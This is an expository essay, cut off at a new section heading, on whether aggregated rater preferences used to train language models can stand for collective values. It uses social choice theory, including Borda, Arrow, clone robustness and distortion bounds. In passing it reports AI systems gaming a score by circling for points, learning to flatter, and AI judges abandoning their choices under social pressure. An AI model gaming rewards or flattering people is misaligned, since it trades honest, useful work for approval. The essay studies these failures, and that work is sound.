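# Aggregated Preferences as a Proxy for Collective Values in AI Training, and the Critique of Consumer Sovereignty

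## How preference data comes to stand for collective values

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Nobody can give a computer a complete list of those values, so developers of language models collect preference data, which is easier to obtain. This data records which of two or more outputs a person chose, ranked higher or rated better. The people who supply it, called raters, may be paid annotators, ordinary users or members of a recruited public sample. Developers pool many raters' choices, fit a scoring function to them and train the model towards outputs that score well. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) identifies the assumption behind most widely used systems, which is that a model that behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values.

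Economics and political theory contain older versions of the same substitution. The doctrine of consumer sovereignty holds that consumers' choices should decide what firms produce, because consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. One family of democratic theories treats elections as a market in which parties supply policies and voters choose among them. Both use the sum of individual choices in place of a judgement about what is good for everyone, and critics have questioned whether it can serve as one.

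A rater might be shown two answers to a user who has asked a chat model whether voting should be compulsory. Answer A sets out the case for and against in four short paragraphs and takes no side. Answer B is longer and more assured, and argues that compulsory voting makes governments fairer. The rater chooses A. The database records the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may think that a chat model should stay neutral on politics, may oppose compulsory voting, may have been following instructions that asked for balance, or may have preferred A because it was shorter.

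### From the click to the trained model

The standard way of turning such clicks into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out its mathematics. For a question x, the method supposes that every possible answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a randomly drawn rater preferring y to another answer y′ depends only on the gap between the two scores. The usual version is the Bradley–Terry model:

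P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88.

Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to estimate them. Each comparison supplies a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small when summed over all comparisons:

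log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

If the network already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the comparison adds about 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards reversing that order. The click on compulsory voting therefore nudges A's score up relative to B's. It also nudges the scores of even-handed answers to other political questions, which the rater never saw, because a reward model must generalise to be useful. Halpern and colleagues say it must generalise to new answers, to new questions, and from the sampled raters to a wider population.

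In the last stage, the developer trains the language model itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from where it began:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the model in training, π_base is the model before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities are. In this notation, a larger β means a weaker penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r(y)). Suppose A and B start equally likely and A scores one point higher, which corresponds to 73 per cent of raters preferring it. The model would then give A in 73 per cent of the cases where it gives either answer if β is 1, and in more than 99 per cent of them if β is 5.

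Even when raters disagree about which of two answers is better, the developer fits a single score to each answer. These scores resolve the disagreement into one ranking, which in an idealised setting is exactly the one that the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would produce.

AI models can also produce the preference labels that human clicks provide. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which people write a list of principles and a model does most of the labelling. The model first drafts an answer and revises it several times, each time to fit a principle from the list, and the last revision becomes training material. A separate feedback model then receives a question, some principles and two candidate answers, and the probability it assigns to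 each answer replaces a human click in the reward model's training. AI labels can match human ones fairly well. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports that on 300 samples human raters agreed with one another almost 80 per cent of the time, and with AI labellers about as often, up to 90.33 per cent.

Developers don't need comparisons for tasks with checkable answers. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, cite DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason using rule-based rewards. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. A written constitution doesn't solve the problem of pooling either, because somebody has to choose its principles and decide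 which takes priority when two conflict. The researchers who wrote the first constitution admitted that they did this "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

### What a click could be evidence of

Preference, choice, interest, welfare, value and moral judgement are easy to confuse because in ordinary cases they agree. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give an example in which some of them differ. A developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. One of these users might be a student on a creative writing course.

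Her choice is the act of clicking "yes". Her preference is the attitude behind it: she would rather have the stories than go without. Her welfare is how well her life goes, and a good story improves her evening. Her interest is whatever would in fact serve her welfare, which may include struggling through her own drafts without a finished story to rely on. Her values include originality, a standard she uses to judge writing but has no occasion to apply when answering a yes-or-no question. Her moral judgement is that nobody should copy an author's work without consent, however much readers would enjoy it. She has answered honestly, but a developer who took her "yes" for a moral judgement would conclude the opposite of what she believes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that counting every "yes" equally makes sense if the aim is immediate enjoyment, but no longer looks appropriate if the aim is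 to learn what people think right, all things considered.

The choice between these targets is an old one in the alignment literature. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things a developer might align a system with and found problems with each.

| Target | What the system does | Difficulty, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literalism: a game-playing agent trained to maximise its score circled for points and never finished the race |
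| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something irrational, ill-informed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | People choose what harms them, want to control or hurt others, and settle for little when they have had little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | A well-informed, rational person can still want something harmful |
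| Interest or well-being | What is best for me, objectively | Stealing may be in my interest, and interests conflict between people |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Someone must select the values, and it is unclear who has the right |

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. Preference data is closest to revealed preferences, but it is unusual even among those, because a rater who picks the wrong answer, unlike a shopper who buys the wrong coat, doesn't have to live with the choice. Gabriel also notes that any behaviour is consistent with many different sets of goals, so inferring goals from behaviour always requires a further assumption about how rational the person was.

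### The proxy argument

Getting from a heap of clicks to collective values takes a chain of inferences which developers seldom write out. Set down in full, the proxy argument has five steps:

1. A label reports what the rater prefers.
2. What the rater prefers reflects what the rater values.
3. The raters stand for the people whom the model will affect.
4. The combined result is a collective value and not an artefact of the rule that combined the labels.
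5. The result remains a valid target once the trained model is in use.

The inference fails if any one of the five steps fails. Sincere labels from an unrepresentative group fail at step 3. Even with a representative sample of sincere raters, a different voting rule could reverse the ranking.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found several of these steps implicit in engineering practice. They separated assumptions that some academic literature defends, such as that preferences exist and can be measured, from six presumptions that practitioners adopt to make the method work. Practitioners presume that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values (close to step 2) and that one model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their utilities (step 4). They presume that preferences can shift with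 time and context without undermining the target (step 5). They also presume that training extracts preferences uniformly, so that a comparison about health care counts the same as one about food, and that preferences enter the model only through the collected data, although developers usually build the reward model from a language model that has its own biases. The sixth presumption, a technical one, is that finite data are enough to find an optimal solution in a complex environment.

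The best case for the proxy is that, as Halpern and colleagues observe, people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at stating what makes it acceptable, since their judgements draw on tacit knowledge and fine trade-offs. The compulsory voting question shows why this is plausible. A rule for a good answer would have to cover how much space each side deserves, when a caveat becomes an evasion, and how to treat an argument that is popular but weak. Few people could write that rule, but many could look at two drafts and say which one handles these matters better. If so, a large set of comparisons contains knowledge that no rulebook does. Some early advocates of learned reward models, whom Lambert and colleagues quote, also described the method as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", meaning that, given enough feedback, the developer need not pick a moral theory.

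Gabriel's answer to that last claim is that relying on people to recognise good conduct still requires someone to decide whose judgment to trust and which data to count, and those are moral decisions. Rodemann and colleagues dispute the asymmetry. They argue that people are reasonably good at defining rational principles and rather bad at acting on them, which would favour written rules over observed choices. Both asymmetries can be real, since a person may judge well whether one paragraph is clear and still be unable to apply the same standard evenly across fifty. In any case, the recognition argument supports only the first two steps, not the claims that the raters represent anyone else or that the rule for combining their judgments is sound.

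### Do labels report preferences?

Even Step 1, which looks like the safest of the five, is complicated by what raters are asked to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers mostly ask raters how well an answer meets a given criterion, such as following the user's instructions or avoiding harm. They call the replies goodness-of-a-kind judgements. A rater who enjoys a partisan essay may correctly mark it down for lack of balance. Her label then reflects how she applied the developer's standard and is weak evidence of what she would rather read. This may help developers build a useful assistant, but it means that part of what the proxy argument treats as "what people prefer" came from whoever wrote the raters' instructions.

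Raters also disagree with one another. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and reward models in earlier work at roughly 60 to 75 per cent. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from a public dataset, and their choices matched its existing labels 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This disagreement doesn't undermine step 1, because two raters who choose differently on compulsory voting may each be reporting a real preference. Step 1 depends on whether the same person gives the same verdict when shown the same pair again.

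People often change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat models should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of them. Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called an answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models on the strong preferences alone. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with close calls being partly guesswork.

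Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two larger datasets. In PRISM, where people scored replies from language models, they found 683 cases where one rater had scored two near-identical items, and in 19.9 per cent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was, the corresponding figure was 35.7 per cent, but it comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the meanings differed enough to justify different scores. For the other three pairs, which meant the same thing, 29.2 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One rater scored a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

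Ghafouri and colleagues sort inconsistent ratings by cause. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and replies because the form requires it. A constructed preference is one that the person assembles on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Among 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given clearly different scores to the same exchange, they classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes are less worrying than they sound, since nobody has a considered view on a greeting and a training set loses little if its greetings carry noisy labels. Constructed preferences are more troubling for the proxy argument because they cluster around value-laden questions. One rater, asked to score a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model, gave it 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing fairness the first time and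 evasion the second.

A defender of RLHF can point out that the Bradley–Terry model allows for wavering. If a rater picks A three times out of four, the implied score gap is about 1.1, and random wavering averages out with enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a steady three-in-four tendency is a weak preference worth learning from, but they object that some of the wavering leans in one direction. An error of that kind stays in the average however many labels a developer collects. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores could be mechanical, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be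 inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

They acknowledge that their method also misses differences in how raters interpret a word. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may rate consistently, but the pooled score will combine two different measurements under one name.

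Wu's main experiment went further and tested whether raters would notice a false record of their own choice. After participants picked the better of two answers, they were asked for their reasons, and in 200 trials the page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to object in 91 per cent of those trials, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. This bears only indirectly on step 1, because someone can click sincerely and forget a minute later, and Wu found that some participants who raised no objection gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The result is evidence against the idea that a click simply records a settled preference, but it does not show that the click was wrong when the rater made it. Replacing human raters with AI judges introduces a different weakness. In Wu's tests, models put under explicit social pressure to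 abandon their stated choice did so at a median rate of 91.4 per cent.

A label can also reflect an answer's style rather than its substance. Raters may choose an answer because it is longer, more neatly laid out or more confident in tone, and since the data records only which answer won, the reward model can't distinguish these reasons from a judgement of substance. Training on this kind of approval can also teach a model to flatter. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after deliberately swapping a growing share of the labels. With clean labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. With half the labels swapped, so that they held no information, it was 0.39, which means that a reward model trained on noise still noticeably ranked answers by length. A bias towards length therefore need not come from raters' tastes, and it grows as labels get worse. The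 usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, would hardly reveal the problem. In the smaller of Wu's two reward models, swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered this accuracy by less than one percentage point, while swapping about 16 per cent halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues still expect labels to work tolerably well where raters share an understanding of the criterion, already hold stable views and face a rating page that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. The recognition argument is strongest for such comparisons. It is weaker on compulsory voting, where people also disagree about how good an answer is.

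Pooled labels can also be more consistent than the individual people who provide them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where adverts should appear in AI answers, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences separately in each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. With reliability this high, a second batch of similar raters on the same task would probably produce much the same overall result. However, the measure cannot distinguish shared judgement from shared bias, because a common tendency to favour long or confident answers would appear in both halves and raise the figure.

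## How training combines conflicting preferences

Suppose that every label is sincere and that the raters perfectly represent the people whom the model will affect. Step 4 of the proxy argument can still fail, because individual rankings don't amount to a group ranking until somebody picks a rule for combining them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, each column running from best to worst:

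| 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | C | C |
| B | C | C | A | B |
| C | B | A | B | A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for every first place and one for every second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head contests, which here form a cycle because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rule drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins.

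Conitzer and colleagues argue that alignment researchers should use social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation rules, to address such problems instead of improvising. They expect wider input to make a system fairer and more broadly accepted, and to improve feedback on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They warn that improvised methods could marginalise whole groups and create conflict between them, or between the AI systems that represent them.

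### Arrow's theorem, and how RLHF differs from an election

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- Its result is a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
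- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to conclude from this that direct public input can never work, because which conditions are worth insisting on depends on the decision. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax independence. Doing so allows many workable rules, but under them an option that nobody is going to choose can affect which of the others wins.

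RLHF also differs from an ordinary election. Voters can normally rank every candidate on a short list, but Dai and Fleisig point out that raters see only a few pairs from an endless supply of possible answers, and that only a few raters see any given answer. An election ends with a winner, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody had written when the raters voted. Some familiar voting requirements, such as the rule that an option ranked first by a majority should win, have no clear meaning in this setting. Dai and Fleisig also think strategic voting is a less pressing concern with so many options, although *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites work on raters who manipulate their labels.

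Dai and Fleisig split the task into generalising from the comparisons to new outputs and combining the views of people who disagree. They say RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalising. That focus makes sense if disagreement is noise around a correct answer. When raters differ over whether a piece of code will run, some of them are wrong, and pooling their labels should bring the estimate closer to the truth. But raters who differ over a political question may all have reported their views accurately, and then the pooled score doesn't estimate anything that existed before the pooling. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that statistical fitting suits errors about a shared truth, but that when differences of opinion are legitimate, the rule for combining them should be judged by the properties it satisfies.

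### The Borda count inside the reward model

The match between reward scores and the Borda count follows from the training objective. Halpern and colleagues derive it for a single question under two idealisations: the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, and the reward model is free to give every answer any score. Training then chooses scores r to minimise the average, over pairs of answers y and z, of

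−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to this quantity. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is how often raters prefer y to a randomly drawn alternative, which is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The averages count a comparison of y with itself as a tie. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

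For example, suppose a model is trained on the preferences of 100 raters, who rank three answers to the question of whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. Answer A argues for a ban, B weighs both sides, and C does the same as B but is longer and less clear. The 55 raters who favour a ban rank A over B over C, and the 45 who oppose it rank B over C over A. Each row below gives the share of raters who prefer that answer to each of the others.

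| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

Raters prefer A to each rival by 55 to 45, but B has the highest average vote share because all 100 raters prefer it to C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three contests. The best overall fit puts B about 0.53 above A and C about 0.99 below A, so the reward model would predict that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do.

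Without C, the only comparison left would be the one A wins by 55 to 45, so training would favour A. Whether the model is trained to argue for a ban or to weigh both sides would therefore depend on whether the pool included a clumsy third draft, which is a kind of dependence that Arrow's independence condition rules out.

Routine data cleaning can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments treat minority labels as noise and replace divided labels with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model, so a 55–45 result becomes 100–0. The method then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first again.

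B may still be the right winner, since every rater put B first or second, while 45 of them put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, which favours compromise answers over polarising ones. Many people would want that on a divisive political question. For a short story, it could lead to bland writing, which is the classic complaint against the rule. Someone who prefers B can also defend C's influence. Opponents of the ban put another answer between B and A, while its supporters put B directly after A. This is some evidence that the opponents feel more strongly about the choice between A and B, but it depends on which drafts are in the pool.

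### Near-duplicate answers

Language models can produce many such drafts, but a model asked the same question many times tends to return a few substantive answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer therefore reflects how the developer sampled and filtered them as much as what people want.

If the example instead has 70 supporters of the ban and 30 opponents, A's average is 0.70, B's is 0.65 and C's is 0.15, so A wins. Adding a paraphrase of C that raters cannot tell apart from the original leaves A's average at 0.70, because A still beats every rival by 70 to 30. B beats both versions of C unanimously, so its average rises to (0.30 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77. B now wins because the least popular answer was duplicated, although 70 per cent of raters put A first and nobody's opinion changed.

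Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a formal requirement that rules out this effect. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and leaves every other score nearly unchanged. They show that standard reward training fails this requirement. The failure comes from how the objective counts opponents, so it would remain even with unlimited data and perfectly honest raters.

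They propose weighting the comparisons. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so answers in a crowded region count for less. In the example, C and its paraphrase would split C's old weight and together count as one opponent, so A would win again. The guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change gradually as answers change. It also requires a measure of distance. As Halpern and colleagues observe, developers would no longer have to detect duplicates, but they would have to decide when two answers count as close. A measure based on wording would treat two sentences that differ only by the word "not" as close, even though they have opposite meanings.

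### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumed a separate score for every answer. A real reward model has to generalise, so it scores answers by their features. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This corresponds to one common design, in which developers replace the final layer of a language model with a scoring layer. They proved that fitting the weights by minimising any of a broad class of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's, can produce a model that ranks one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

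Their proof uses six answers described by two numerical features, here called detail and warmth for illustration. Answer P has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, Q has 1 unit of each, and R has none of either. Each has a near-twin with slightly less detail. R's twin also has more warmth, and the increase is half the size of the reduction in detail. Sixty per cent of the raters like detail and value warmth four times as highly. The other 40 per cent dislike detail and are indifferent to warmth. Everyone prefers R's twin to R, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

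However, the large differences between P, Q and R dominate the fit. The majority ranks these three from most to least detailed and the minority ranks them in the reverse order, so detail alone can account for both rankings. When the twins are very close to their originals, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.27 for detail and 0 for warmth. R's twin has slightly less detail than R, so it scores lower, even though every rater prefers it.

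More data wouldn't fix this failure, since Ge and colleagues already assume that each rater has ranked all the answers. The model can also represent each rater individually, because simple weights on the same two features reproduce each person's ranking exactly. In practice, training usually adjusts the features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues treat the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case, though they cite later work that extends the failure to richer reward models. Perfect unanimity is rare among real raters, and the proof doesn't show how often a trained model contradicts it. The result matters because every standard voting rule preserves unanimous preferences in an ordinary election, while reward learning doesn't guarantee this.

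Ge and colleagues also propose a fix. Their rule first excludes any weights that would reverse a unanimous preference. Of the answers that the remaining weights could rank first, it chooses the one with the most majority victories, then fills each lower place in the same way. The developer needs to know only which preferences are unanimous and which way each majority leans, and could estimate both by sampling. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing RLHF methods.

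### How strongly people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. For example, one answer to a question about hair loss might include a joke and another might not. Sixty people enjoy the joke slightly and gain 0.1 from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people have lost their hair through illness and gain 0.9 if the joke is left out. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the joke wins by 60 to 40, even though the total gain from including it is 6 and the total gain from leaving it out is 36.

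People waver, however, and this carries some of the missing information. If each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing y over z is σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is the rater's benefit from an answer and η measures how reliably choices follow benefits. With η at 5, the people who mildly enjoy the joke choose it only 62 per cent of the time, while those it hurts avoid it 99 per cent of the time. The plain answer then wins by 62 to 38. The joke regains its majority only when η exceeds about 16, because even mild preferences then produce fairly steady choices. The assumption that people waver most when they care least fits the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

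Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much benefit a method can lose even with this help. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could have given its users, divided by the average benefit that the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what was achievable. When each rater supplies one comparison, no rule of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

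(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 once η is large. For the Borda count, and hence for RLHF without its penalty for drifting from the starting model, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this expression. The formulas give these values:

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Best guarantee possible for any rule | Upper limit for Borda |
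|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case lies between the values in the last two columns. For large η, it is at least about η, which is about twice the best possible value.

The lower bound comes from a population in which a few people care a great deal. Let η be 5, and suppose that 2.5 per cent of users gain 1 from a particular answer and nothing from the others, while everyone else gains 0.01 from each answer except that one. Every head-to-head comparison then comes out almost exactly even, because the small group chooses its favourite nearly every time and everyone else chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The particular answer gives about two and a half times the average benefit of any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer it is. If there are many answers, a rule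 based on these comparisons can do no better than chance and will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

The penalty for drifting can make the result far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with a popular answer that appears in most of the comparisons but that the starting model almost never produces. Two other answers usually lose to it. One is mildly useful to the majority, and the other is very useful to a tiny minority. The minority choose their answer so firmly that it beats the popular answer slightly more often than the majority's answer does, so it gets a higher score. The penalty keeps the model from moving to the popular answer, so the model settles on the minority's answer, which does much less good on average than the majority's. In such cases, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η.

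*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Haghtalab also co-wrote, analyses a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. Without a mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the loss stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The mismatch should be small if a developer collects comparisons on the starting model's own outputs, but it may not be if the developer reuses comparisons of other models' outputs. If RLHF is judged by average benefit, disagreement among users is therefore a much weaker objection than the exponential result suggested, although some loss remains under any rule.

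Public rankings of AI models face the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked model could, in the worst case, be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. They also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because this type of ranking depends on which models users compare with each other.

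### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

The single score forces a cycle like the one among the 23 voters into a ranking. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use such a score. Instead, the developer trains a model that predicts, for any two answers, how often raters prefer one to the other. The developer then sets up a game in which two language models answer the same question, and each one's payoff is its predicted margin over the other. The aim is to train a model that no rival can beat on average, usually by having it play against versions of itself.

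For a single question and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a much older idea from voting theory. Let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that the expected value of M against any other assignment is at least zero. Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery gives A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with probability 1/11. Always answering A against this lottery would win by 1 vote with probability 7/11, lose by 7 with probability 1/11 and otherwise tie, for an expected margin of zero. The same is true of always answering B or C.

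Nash learning also achieves the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues found to be possible, with or without the penalty. Their proof is short. Let L be the slope of σ at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be (σ(η) − 1/2) / η. For any benefits u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(L·u − ℓ·v)

The Nash solution wins at least half the time, on average, against every permitted rival, including the model with the highest average benefit. Averaging the inequality over users and answers gives 0 ≤ L·W(Nash) − ℓ·W(best), where W is average benefit. The ratio of W(best) to W(Nash) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound stated above. Borda's bound contains a square because its proof has to use the inequality twice, once for the winner and once for the best answer, since Borda compares each with the overall pool of opponents and never directly with the other.

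Maximal lotteries have an optimal worst case, but their results can still be unattractive. When one answer beats all the others, the lottery gives that answer every time. With 55 supporters of the car ban and 45 opponents, a Nash-trained model would always argue for the ban, and 45 per cent of people would always get the answer they liked least. The lottery uses chance only when majorities form a cycle, and it doesn't use chance to give minorities a share. Exact copies of an answer don't distort a maximal lottery, but according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can, however close they are.

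Conitzer and colleagues mention other ways to avoid settling on one answer. A developer could decide that fairness requires varying the reply to a controversial question, because any single reply leaves out something that one side considers relevant. The developer could also use a rule for electing committees to pick a small set of answers that collectively reflect what the voters want, and have the model present them together. On the car ban, that might give the reader a case for and a case against, even if no voter ranked a neutral answer first.

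### Asking for more, and answering groups separately

Developers can recover some of the lost information by asking each rater for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues give the example of two answers, one worth 2 to everybody, the other worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to make that choice, because the result is 50–50 whether the public is indifferent between two answers or split into equal camps with strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per person, and fairly mild assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of answers, a developer can work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information. The time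 a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

This is consistent with the limits on distortion. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to raters who make several comparisons, but only for rules, such as Borda and maximal lotteries, that avoid favouring an answer that loses every majority contest. An elaborate rule outside that class could do better by using information about which choices came from the same person, which standard RLHF ignores once it has pooled the labels. But a rule that sometimes favours an answer rejected by a majority in every contest would be hard to defend to that majority.

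Another reply is to give different users different answers. Half of users might gain 1 from one answer and nothing from the other, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Any fixed policy then yields an average of 0.5, but a model that knows which half a user belongs to can yield 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a training method that matches the best possible distortion for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but is much larger if one group is very small.

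They tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. On average across runs, the best single choice for the worst-served group would have given that group 8 per cent more benefit than the new method did and 28 per cent more than Nash learning did. Coffee suits the method well because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Helping someone write a convincing fake news report is different because it might deceive people other than the user. Giving each group its own answer can satisfy more users, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when a group's preferred answer affects people outside the group.

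### What a better rule takes for granted

Better rules can stop the number of paraphrases from deciding an outcome, keep a unanimous preference from being lost in the fit, and limit how much average benefit is lost. Conitzer and colleagues make a strong case for choosing a rule deliberately, since a developer who uses RLHF without considering these issues has still chosen one. But the results also count against step 4 as it stands, because the raters' rankings on the car ban can make either A or B the winner, depending on what else was in the pool and how the developer cleaned the labels. Calling either result the collective value requires a reason, from outside the labels, to prefer the rule that produced it.

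All the rules above also assume that the labels are fit to combine. If raters on both sides of the car question choose whichever answer is longer, Nash learning will learn to give long answers, and comparisons weighted against clones will carry the same bias. If every rater prefers a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, a rule that respects unanimity must rank the falsehood higher. Distortion measures losses against the greatest average benefit. This assumes that one person's 0.9 is comparable with another's, and it counts the pleasure someone takes in a cruel answer at the same rate as the relief of someone it spares. Arrow distinguished people's tastes from their values, but his theorem holds for rankings of either kind. A rule for combining preferences treats considered judgements, passing whims and the effects of a badly worded instruction in the same way.

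## Whose preferences are counted

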